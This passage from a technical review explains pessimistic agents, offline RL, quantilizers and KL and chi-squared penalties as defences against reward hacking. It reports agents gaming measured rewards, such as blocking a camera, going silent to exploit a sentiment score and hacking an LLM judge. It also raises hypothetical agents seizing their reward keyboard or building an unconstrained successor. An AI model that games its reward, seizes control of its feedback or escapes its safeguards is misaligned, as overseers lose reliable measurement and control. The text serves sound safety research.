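All of this assumes that the true environment is among the agent's world-models and, for the performance results, that the mentor's true policy is among its models of the mentor. The rewards the agent observes must also stay above some fixed positive number, which designers can arrange by rescaling them. The agent has to believe that a reward of zero is possible but never receive one, or it might never stop asking for help. For the safety result, the world-models must include everything that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory. That is far too many models for a real computer, and Cohen and Hutter say that their agent is tractable only with a very simple set of models. The performance results hold only in the limit and do not show how long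 the agent takes to catch up with its mentor.

### Does the pessimist beat its mentor?

None of the three results guarantees that the agent will outperform its mentor, but Cohen and Hutter prove that it does in one toy case. The agent can choose heads, for a reward of 1, or tails, for a reward of 0.5. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin and so earns 0.75 on average. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, so it earns more than the mentor on average.

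For harder tasks, they argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent should be able to use any pattern that the evidence makes at least 99% likely to be real. The agent's advantage over a human mentor then depends on how often people overlook such patterns. They suggest, hesitantly, that people do so very often. This is plausible, but the safety result may require far more than 99% pessimism. At a $\beta$ of 0.99999999, the agent can rely only on patterns that are almost beyond doubt, and people probably overlook fewer of those.

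Pessimism can also deter an agent from doing something new and beneficial. A twin model can predict disaster after the first successful treatment of a disease as easily as after the first toxic leak. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid the leak may well avoid the treatment too, unless the mentor treats the disease first.

### Asking for help before irreversible acts

Some mistakes can't be undone, and a learner without help may have no safe way to find out which ones. If one of two unmarked doors leads to high rewards for ever and the other to low rewards for ever, a learner that tries one could be stuck with low rewards. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use this kind of problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* to argue that an agent in a high-stakes setting needs a mentor.

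Their agent represents each situation as a point in $n$-dimensional space. It assumes that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent looks for earlier situations in which the mentor, when asked, chose that action. If one is close enough to the present situation, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks what the mentor would do and does that.

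Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and makes every decision. An agent that goes through the wrong door therefore keeps losing by comparison at every later step. Over $T$ steps, both the total shortfall and the number of queries grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

Both shrink to zero as a share of $T$, so the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient, but this takes a very long time with many dimensions. For a million steps, the expression is about 32,000 with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten, ignoring constants.

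The method also requires exact distances between situations, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar ones. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has such a detector and that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also isn't designed to outperform the mentor, since the agent learns only from the mentor's actions and never observes a reward, so it can't tell when another action would be better. Plaut and colleagues describe an earlier result by Kosoy in which an agent with a limited mentor eventually earns the best possible reward. That result requires a finite number of states and a mentor who never takes an unsafe action but has some chance of taking the best one.

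*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the earlier pessimistic design and lets the agent learn from rewards. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes that a reward of $-L$, for some large $L$, is also possible. It otherwise maximises expected reward as usual. After a long run of good rewards, it believes that trying something new could gain it little and lose it a lot.

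Suppose $L$ is 99 and that, even under its best plan, the agent sees a 2% chance of receiving −99 at every step from now on. Its expected value is at most

$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times (-99) = -1.$$

Whenever the value is −1 or lower, a mentor takes the next step. Mentors also take over at random times, for longer periods, so that the agent can learn how much reward their strategies earn.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that over $T$ steps, the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows hardly faster than $T^{2/3}$. The 2020 paper doesn't prove a rate. The fraction of steps on which mentors act falls to zero, but it can fall very slowly. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and the schedule used in the proof, mentors act about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about 26% around the billionth.

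The agent also never causes a given event before a mentor does, as long as $L$ is at least $2^{K+C}$. Here $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise the event, and $C$ is a constant. An event with $K = 100$ needs an $L$ above $10^{30}$, which makes the bound on how often the agent needs rescuing useless in practice.

This agent isn't computable, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. They acknowledge that the handcuffs would also block good outcomes beyond the mentors' abilities, which is a serious limitation if the aim is to outperform the mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that these are safe. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might then be unable to stop.

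### Learning from recordings alone

Pessimism is much more practical when the data are fixed. *Offline reinforcement learning* (offline RL) trains a policy on recorded behaviour and rewards, and doesn't let the policy act until training is over. An action that looks good by chance therefore keeps looking good, because the policy can't try it during training.

For example, suppose the recordings contain one strategy that demonstrators used 1,000 times, with an average score of 0.8. They also contain 100 other strategies that demonstrators tried once each, and each of these scores 1 or 0 with equal probability. About 50 of them will have scored 1, so choosing the strategy with the highest average means choosing one of these, whose true mean is 0.5. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020), by Jin, Yang and Wang, calls this kind of error spurious correlation.

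The usual remedy is to rank options by a *lower confidence bound*, which is the estimate minus a penalty that is larger when there is less data. With a penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a strategy that appears $n$ times, the bound is 0.77 for the well-tested strategy and 0 for the lucky ones.

A short proof shows why this works. Let $r(a)$ be the true mean score of strategy $a$, $\hat r(a)$ its average in the recordings and $b(a)$ a penalty at least as large as the difference between them. If $\hat a$ is the strategy with the highest lower bound, then for any other strategy $a$

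$$r(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat a) - b(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(a) - b(a) \;\ge\; r(a) - 2b(a).$$

The outer inequalities hold because each estimate is within its penalty of the truth. The middle one holds because $\hat a$ has the highest lower bound. So the chosen strategy is at most $2b(a)$ worse than any alternative $a$, however little is known about the other strategies. In particular, it beats the demonstrator's average if the recordings contain some strategy that exceeds that average by more than twice its own penalty.

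Jin and colleagues extend the idea to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the value $Q$ of every action, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, and uses the reduced values to estimate those of the step before. Without the penalty, the final policy can fall short of the best policy because of errors in the states it visits and in the states the best policy would visit. The penalty removes the loss from overestimates in the policy's own states, but no method can remove the loss from poor data on what the best policy does, because the recordings don't contain that information. Jin and colleagues prove that their algorithm is close to the best possible for a class of tasks with a linear structure, even if the recordings don't cover every state and action.

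A suitable penalty is much harder to calculate with neural networks. The network gives a value to every action, including those missing from the recordings, and some of these values will be far too high. Training then uses the highest value at one step to compute the values at the step before, so a single overestimate can spread backwards through the whole task. *Conservative Q-learning*, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the estimated values of actions that the recordings don't cover. Other methods build a pessimistic model of the environment or keep the policy close to the demonstrator's.

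### Joining parts of different demonstrations

Offline RL can outperform every recorded demonstration by joining parts of several. Suppose two couriers cross the same bridge on the way to a customer, and one takes a faster route to the bridge while the other takes a faster route from it. Offline RL can combine the two faster halves into a route quicker than either courier's.

| | Start to bridge | Bridge to customer | Total |
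|---|---|---|---|
| First courier | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Second courier | 25 minutes | 12 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Joined route | 10 minutes | 12 minutes | 22 minutes |

The algorithm first finds that the best way to continue from the bridge takes 12 minutes. It then works back to the start, where the first courier's route to the bridge gives a total of 22 minutes and the second courier's gives 37. It chooses the 22-minute route, although nobody has made the whole trip that way. A clone that copies each courier half the time takes 38.5 minutes on average. It takes the 22-minute route on a quarter of its trips, but does not favour it for being faster.

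This works only if the two couriers are in the same state at the bridge. If the first courier got there quickly by draining the battery of an electric bike, it may be impossible to match the second courier's 12 minutes from there. The state description then has to include the battery level.

Joining parts of different demonstrations can also produce a reward hack. In Farquhar and colleagues' Camera Dropbox task, one demonstrator might clumsily push a block in front of the camera and then give up. Another might start with the camera already blocked and push both blocks into the hole. Neither has carried out the whole multi-step hack, but offline RL can join the two parts, and a penalty for rare data won't prevent this if both parts are common enough.

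### When offline RL beats cloning

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches using a number $C^*$. This is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, between how often the best policy visits the state and takes the action and how often the recordings do. It is 1 if the recordings come from the best policy itself. For a single choice between strategies, it is 1 divided by the best strategy's share of the recordings.

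For a single choice, the lower-confidence-bound method has a shortfall of order $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ with $N$ recordings, so it approaches the best strategy even if demonstrators rarely use it. But if demonstrators use the best strategy more than half the time, copying their most common choice is much better. For example, if they use it 80% of the time, the chance that it isn't the most common choice in 50 recordings is at most about 1 in 70,000, while the square-root expression is still 0.16. Copying also doesn't require the rewards.

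The comparison changes if the right choice depends on the situation. With $S$ different situations, where $S$ is at least two, the shortfall of the pessimistic method is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N},$$

ignoring logarithms. With 100 situations and 10,000 recordings, this is 0.01 when $C^*$ is 1, 0.11 when it is 2 and 0.31 when it is 10. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general, even with expert recordings, where this method matches the rate of cloning. The designers don't need to know $C^*$ in advance. For tasks with many steps, the results are similar but leave a gap for data that are nearly, but not quite, expert.

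Offline RL therefore helps most when only a minority of the recorded actions are good, or when different demonstrators are good at different parts of the task. Cloning would copy the poor majority no matter how many recordings it was trained on. When the demonstrators are nearly always right, offline RL adds little and relies on a reward that may be wrong. Rashidinejad and colleagues also note that, in earlier experiments, methods that keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour did better on nearly expert data, while methods that learn a model of the environment did better on randomly collected data.

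### Pessimism about learned rewards

The reward may be learned from people's comparisons, as in T-REX or in the training of chatbots. A reward model fitted to very few comparisons can be badly overconfident. Suppose people preferred detailed replies to short ones in 700 of 1,000 comparisons, and preferred replies with jokes to short ones in all of only four comparisons. T-REX's loss keeps falling as the score for jokes rises, so the best fit gives jokes an unlimited advantage.

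A pessimistic method instead uses the lowest plausible value of each win rate. At 95% confidence, the lower limit is about 68% for detailed replies and 47% for replies with jokes. The method therefore chooses detailed replies, since jokes might make replies worse. To use jokes, the designers need more comparisons of replies that contain them.

With neural networks, designers often use an *ensemble* instead of a formal limit. They train several reward models separately, for example from different random starting points, and score each action by the lowest prediction. When the models disagree about an action, the lowest prediction is usually well below the average, so the policy gains little from choosing it. Ebtekar and Cohen describe work in which Coste and colleagues maximise the worst case among several reward models.

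An ensemble protects against errors only where its members disagree, and models with the same design that learn from the same data may well all generalise in the same wrong direction. Suppose the drinks robot's ensemble consists of $3 + 6v$ and $4 + 5.5v$. Each is within 1 of the true return in all three demonstrations. Both rise with speed, so the worst-case estimate is highest at speed 10, where it is 59 and the true return is 0. Adding $10v - v^2$ to the ensemble would reduce the chosen speed to 5.

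### More data on the wrong score

In the constructed example with four strategies, the measured reward is exact for A, B and C and completely wrong for D, which interferes with the check. Suppose the designers choose the strategy with the highest lower confidence bound, calculated as mean measured reward minus $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations that use the strategy. Suppose also that each strategy appears exactly as often as the demonstrator's frequencies predict. With 1,000 demonstrations, for example, B appears 190 times and has a lower bound of $0.7 - 1/\sqrt{190} = 0.63$.

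| Demonstrations | A | B | C | D | Choice | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0 | B | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.68 | C | 0.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.90 | D | 0 |

More data help at first, and once there are about 1,700 demonstrations the method chooses C, the best strategy. But from about 44,000 onwards it chooses D, and adding more data doesn't change that. Pessimism only delays this failure, since without the penalty the method would choose D as soon as D appeared once.

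A larger penalty delays the switch to D further. For scores between 0 and 1, the average of $n$ independent results is within $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the true mean at least 73% of the time. Doubling the penalty to $2/\sqrt{n}$ raises this to over 99.9%, but both switches then take four times as many demonstrations. The switch from B to C is delayed by that factor, and the switch to D happens at about 178,000 demonstrations.

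The penalty corrects for *sampling error*, which is the difference between an average and the value it would approach with unlimited data. D's measured reward really is 1.0, so there is no sampling error to correct. Jin and colleagues assume that the same reward function produces the recorded rewards and judges the final policy. If the designers care about something else, the proofs still apply, but only to the measured reward.

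Pessimism about what the reward measures might work better. Cohen and Hutter imagine an agent in Oxford whose operators type in its reward at a keyboard. One world-model predicts that the reward is whatever someone types, and another predicts that it is how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary agent might seize the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models would expect little reward from seizing it, because the second model predicts that the operators would be unhappy. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal motivation.

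The argument depends on the agent never having seen the hack rewarded. In the constructed example, the demonstrations show D earning the top score, so an agent that learns from them soon discards any model in which interfering with the check earns nothing. The theorem about unprecedented events doesn't help, because the demonstrator has already interfered with the check.

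## Keeping the optimiser close to the demonstrator's behaviour

In the constructed example, the data that make pessimism fail also show that the demonstrator uses D, the strategy that interferes with the check, only one time in 1,000. Designers can use this by limiting how much more often the policy takes an action than the demonstrator does. D then stays fairly rare however high its measured reward is, and designers don't need to know which strategy is bad. The limit also restricts the excellent strategy C, which the demonstrator uses nearly as rarely.

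### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* chooses at random from the best-scoring share $q$ of what the demonstrator might do, where the designers pick $q$. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results.

1. It ranks the actions that the demonstrator might take by measured reward.
2. It keeps actions from the top down until they account for a share $q$ of the demonstrator's choices.
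3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to how often the demonstrator takes it.

An "action" here can be a strategy for the whole task. With $q$ at 100% the quantilizer simply imitates the demonstrator, and with a very small $q$ it always takes the highest-scoring action the demonstrator would ever take.

In the example, the top 20% of the demonstrator's choices consists of B (19%), C (0.9%) and D (0.1%). A quantilizer with $q$ at 20% therefore chooses B 95% of the time, C 4.5% and D 0.5%. Its true return is $0.95 \times 0.7 + 0.045 \times 0.9 = 0.706$, above the demonstrator's 0.541. With $q$ at 1%, it chooses only C or D. The true return rises to 0.81, but the chance of D is now 10%. With $q$ at 0.1%, it always chooses D and the true return is 0.

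The harm in these cases follows from a general bound. Let $c(a)$ be the harm of action $a$, meaning the amount by which its measured reward exceeds its true return, and suppose that this is never negative. The quantilizer takes any action at most $1/q$ times as often as the demonstrator does, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] = \sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\pi_E(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c].$$

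The demonstrator's expected harm in the example is 0.001, because D has a harm of 1 and the other strategies have none. The bound is 0.005 when $q$ is 20% and 0.1 when $q$ is 1%. The quantilizer's expected harm equals the bound in both cases because D ranks first.

No other method can give a better guarantee from the same information. If a policy takes some action 50 times as often as the demonstrator does, all the hidden harm might lie in that action, which would make the expected harm 50 times the demonstrator's. Among policies that stay within a given multiple, the quantilizer has the highest measured reward, because it raises the probability of the best-scoring actions to the limit before it uses any others.

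The guarantee depends on the assumption that harm is never negative. If a demonstrator does one unit of unmeasured good half the time and one unit of unmeasured damage the other half, the average harm is zero, so the formula would give an upper limit of zero on the quantilizer's expected harm. But if the damaging actions score slightly higher, a quantilizer with $q$ at 50% chooses only those. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines other assumptions. If unmeasured benefits have no limit but unmeasured losses do, either full optimisation or plain imitation has a better guarantee than anything in between. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

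Carey also tested approximate quantilizers, made by cloning only the top-scoring demonstrations, in three simulated tasks. In one task, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but the measured reward was how far it leaned. An RL agent trained on that reward leaned forwards and fell over. The quantilizers did better than RL agents trained on the measured reward in all three tasks. They did clearly better than plain imitation in the hopping task at a $q$ of 1%, but slightly worse in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theory gives a guarantee.

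Long tasks weaken the bound if the quantilizer works step by step. Suppose a hack takes two steps, and the demonstrator takes each one independently one time in 100, so completes the hack once in 10,000 attempts. Quantilizing each step with $q$ at 10% can raise the probability of each step to one in ten, and of the whole hack to one in 100. Quantilizing over whole strategies with the same $q$ could raise the probability of the hack to at most one in 1,000. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and that much depends on the choice of base distribution.

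In a large task nobody can list every strategy, so the simplest way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw $N$ attempts from an imitator and keep the one with the best score. This chooses any strategy at most $N$ times as often as the imitator does, so the bound holds with $1/N$ in place of $q$. In the example, keeping the best of 100 attempts gave a true return of 0.74, compared with 0.81 for an exact quantilizer with $q$ at 1%. The system has to generate 100 attempts for every one it uses.

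### The KL penalty

Most designers use a softer limit that they can build into training. The *KL penalty* (after Kullback and Leibler) charges the policy for departing from a *base policy* $\pi_0$, which is usually a behavioural clone of the demonstrator. The training objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(a)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

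With natural logarithms, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is measured in *nats*. A policy that always uses D departs from the demonstrator by $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats. In language-model training, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model usually scores the finished reply, while the penalty applies to each token (a word or part of a word).

A short calculation gives the best policy for this objective. Let

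$$\pi_\lambda(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\lambda},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and substituting for $\pi_0$ turns the objective into

$$\lambda \log Z - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero when $\pi = \pi_\lambda$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the same result by treating the base policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence.

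The exponential makes the outcome very sensitive to $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the optimum multiplies D's probability relative to A's by $e^{5}$, about 148. Halving $\lambda$ squares this factor, which raises it to about 22,000. The table uses the demonstrator's exact frequencies as the base policy.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Measured reward | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 80% | 19% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
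| Quantilizer, $q$ = 20% | 0 | 95% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Quantilizer, $q$ = 2% | 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Quantilizer, $q$ = 1% | 0 | 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Quantilizer, $q$ = 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| KL penalty, $\lambda$ = 0.2 | 57% | 37% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| KL penalty, $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 28% | 49% | 17% | 5% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| KL penalty, $\lambda$ = 0.05 | 1% | 17% | 45% | 37% | 0.90 | 0.53 |

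With $\lambda$ at 0.05, the policy performs slightly worse than the demonstrator, although its measured reward is far higher. The true return peaks at about 0.65, near $\lambda = 0.08$. When both have the same 5% chance of choosing D, the quantilizer's true return is 0.76 and the KL-penalised policy's is 0.64. The KL-penalised policy does worse because it still uses the mediocre strategy A more than a quarter of the time.

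If the base policy gives an action zero probability, taking it even once in a million attempts makes the KL penalty infinite. *Total variation*, another measure of distance, can be much worse because it counts only how much probability moves between actions. With a budget of 10 percentage points, the optimum for measured reward moves all 10 from A to D, and the true return falls to 0.49. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total-variation limit only reward-maximising actions ever gain probability, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

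### When the base policy is only an imitation

A real base policy is an imperfect copy of the demonstrator, so a policy can incur no KL penalty and still behave differently from the demonstrator. Suppose a demonstrator never deletes a client's files, but the imitator gives deletion a probability of 0.5% because it hasn't seen enough data to rule it out. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the demonstrator. Training the imitator makes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{demonstrator} \,\|\, \text{imitator})$ small, and the penalty keeps $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{imitator})$ small, but neither limits $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{demonstrator})$.

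Cohen and colleagues show that the problem is worst in new situations. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable model of the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight. Their proof resembles the one about twin world-models for the pessimistic agent, but here the twins are a problem for the designers. Each model of the demonstrator has a twin that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, and then switches to maximising reward. If the switch takes $\Delta$ extra bits to describe, the twin starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight and keeps that share until the event. After the event, the imitator therefore assigns any sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the reward-maximising policy assigns it, so the policy's total KL divergence from the imitator is at most $\Delta$ bits.

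Here $\Delta$ covers a description of the event, the reward and a target level of reward, plus a small constant. It doesn't depend on how long the new behaviour lasts. If $\Delta$ is 30 bits, the switch adds at most 21 nats to the total, or about 0.002 nats per token over the next 10,000 tokens. A designer who watched the per-token average would notice almost nothing, so Cohen and colleagues advise practitioners to think about the total instead.

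More demonstrations help very little. As they accumulate, simple events stop being unprecedented, so the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred takes longer to describe. But the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

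They also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. An RL agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student played by unmodified Mixtral, which was also the agent's base policy. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation. A constant penalty per token had worked badly, because it either stopped the agent from learning or became negligible once the agent found a high-reward strategy.

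With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used most of its budget at the start to establish the silence, and continuing it then used little more. With 10 nats it did this less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the base model above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

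With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does only once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent after remarks like the student's, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the base model's imitation of it. This supports the claim that an imitator gives too much probability to simple, unhuman behaviour and that RL can exploit it. It is weaker support for the full theorem, because the experiment involved only seven trained agents, one of which was left out for learning poorly, and didn't test whether near-optimal strategies are generally simple.

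Cohen and colleagues propose using Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator, which asks for help when its models of the demonstrator disagree, as the base policy. This imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, as long as the true model is among those it considers. Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the demonstrator, and can't do anything the demonstrator would never do. Nobody knows how to build such an imitator at scale, and they are reluctant to endorse an ensemble as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic.

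The remedy would also fail in the constructed example, because the demonstrator there actually uses D, and a 10-nat budget is more than enough to make D certain even with a perfect base policy.

### Rewards with extreme errors

The KL penalty has a second weakness, which appears even when the base policy matches the demonstrator exactly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely if the error in the reward is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

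Suppose rewards are never negative and exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ under the base policy. A policy that raises this probability to $10/t$ has an average reward of at least 10. The KL cost is roughly

$$\frac{10}{t}\,\log\frac{10/t}{1/t^2} = \frac{10}{t}\log(10\,t).$$

For a $t$ of 1,000 this is about 0.09 nats, and for a million it is under 0.0002. The policy can gain any amount of average reward with almost no KL divergence, by very occasionally earning an extremely high score. With an exponential tail, where the probability of exceeding $t$ is $e^{-t}$, the same strategy requires about 10 nats however large $t$ is.

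If the true return has light tails but the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high measured reward while staying extremely close to the base policy and performing no better than it does. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true return are light-tailed and independent, and the true return has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true return without limit.

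Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models for language and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores and found little to exploit. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Heavy tails are therefore probably not the main problem with reward models of this kind. Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward may differ, but a reward with a fixed maximum rules out the catastrophe that heavy tails can cause.

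However, a fixed maximum isn't enough for good results. Every measured reward in the constructed example lies between 0 and 1, but the KL-penalised policy still fails because the error isn't independent of the true return. D has the largest error because it does none of the task. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the two probably aren't independent in practice either.

### Chi-squared penalties

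The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of how much more often the policy takes an action. The *chi-squared* penalty uses the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - 1\Big].$$

Always using B gives a KL divergence of 1.7 and a chi-squared divergence of 4.3, while always using D gives 6.9 and 999. The KL penalty is therefore about four times as large for D as for B, and the chi-squared penalty is more than 200 times as large.

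Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee for this penalty from the correlation $\kappa$ between the measured and true rewards under the base policy. If $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_*$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under that policy and $\kappa$ is positive, then

$$\frac{J^*(\pi) - J^*(\pi_0)}{\sigma_*} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{J_m(\pi) - J_m(\pi_0)}{\sigma_m} - \sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}\right).$$

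A gain in measured reward is real if it is large enough relative to the distance from the base policy. The bound suggests maximising $J_m(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ with $\lambda = \sigma_m\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$, so a better measure needs a smaller penalty.

In the constructed example, $\kappa$ is 0.93, $\sigma_m$ is 0.087 and $\lambda$ is 0.031. The optimal policy uses B 78% of the time, C 19% and D 3%. Its true return is 0.72, and the formula guarantees at least 0.67. This return is higher than any setting of the KL penalty achieves. It is lower than the best quantilizer's, but the policy uses D less than a third as often.

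Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to compare *occupancy*, meaning how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there. They do this because in long tasks, a small change in each action can lead to very different states. In their simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks close to the base policy action by action, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A discriminator network estimates the ratio between the two policies' occupancies.

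The penalties were tested on tasks with known loopholes. In the traffic task, for example, the measured reward was average speed, and RL without a penalty raised it by having self-driving cars block the motorway's on-ramps. The table gives median true returns over five runs; higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
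| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes (grid world) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Every penalty in the table prevented the disasters in the third column, but only the occupancy penalty improved much on the base policy in the pandemic and glucose tasks. For single chatbot replies, penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent. The advantage of chi-squared over KL in this setting was 0.13, smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Each figure comes from the penalty strength that gave the best true return, but designers usually can't observe the true return.

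Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reach a similar recommendation from the theory of offline RL. They show that a mixture of the two penalties limits the ratio $\pi(a)/\pi_0(a)$ to about $1 + R/\lambda$ for rewards between 0 and $R$, ignoring constants, whereas KL alone allows up to about $e^{R/\lambda}$. With $R$ at 1 and $\lambda$ at 0.1, the limits are 11 and 22,000. Their method, χPO, is a one-line change to *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Under some assumptions, χPO is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. One assumption is that the comparisons reflect the true reward, so the guarantee, like those for other pessimistic methods, covers only errors from having too little data.

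### Recent tests on language models

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. It trained Llama-3.1-8B on scores from a judge built on a 14-billion-parameter model, then used a much larger model to evaluate the results. Training without a KL penalty produced severe reward hacking. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 made little difference, and all the trained policies hacked the judge in similar ways. The paper notes that Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that a KL penalty brought no measurable improvement on their more reliable reward.

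This seems to conflict with the chatbot result of Laidlaw and colleagues, where the penalty helped a lot, but they searched a wide range of strengths and kept the best, while the 2026 test stopped at 0.1. Values of $\lambda$ also aren't comparable across experiments, because $\lambda$ is in units of reward, so if a reward model's scores double, $\lambda$ has to double to have the same effect. A fair reading is that a strong enough KL penalty can prevent hacking, since an infinite one leaves the base policy unchanged, but that the penalty weights in the 2026 test didn't.

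Some developers now leave the penalty out. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples and proposes a different kind of regularisation to mitigate reward hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the correlation framework.

### Choosing the limit when nobody can see the hack

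The tables can include true returns because D is known to be worthless in this example. In practice, designers see only the measured reward, which keeps rising as they loosen the limit, so they need another basis for choosing $q$ or $\lambda$.

Designers can choose a quantilizer's $q$ based on the harm they are willing to accept. If the demonstrator's expected harm is at most $k$ and the designers will tolerate an expected harm of $H$, the bound requires $q \ge k/H$. With $k$ at 0.001 and $H$ at 0.01, $q$ must be at least 10%, which gives a true return of 0.71 in the example. Designers can estimate $k$ with an audit. If experts check 3,000 randomly chosen demonstrations and find no hacks, they can be 95% confident that the demonstrator hacks at most one time in 1,000, which puts $k$ at 0.001 if each hack has a harm of 1. With only 300 clean demonstrations, the limit is one in 100, and the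 same tolerance requires a $q$ of 100%, which is plain imitation.

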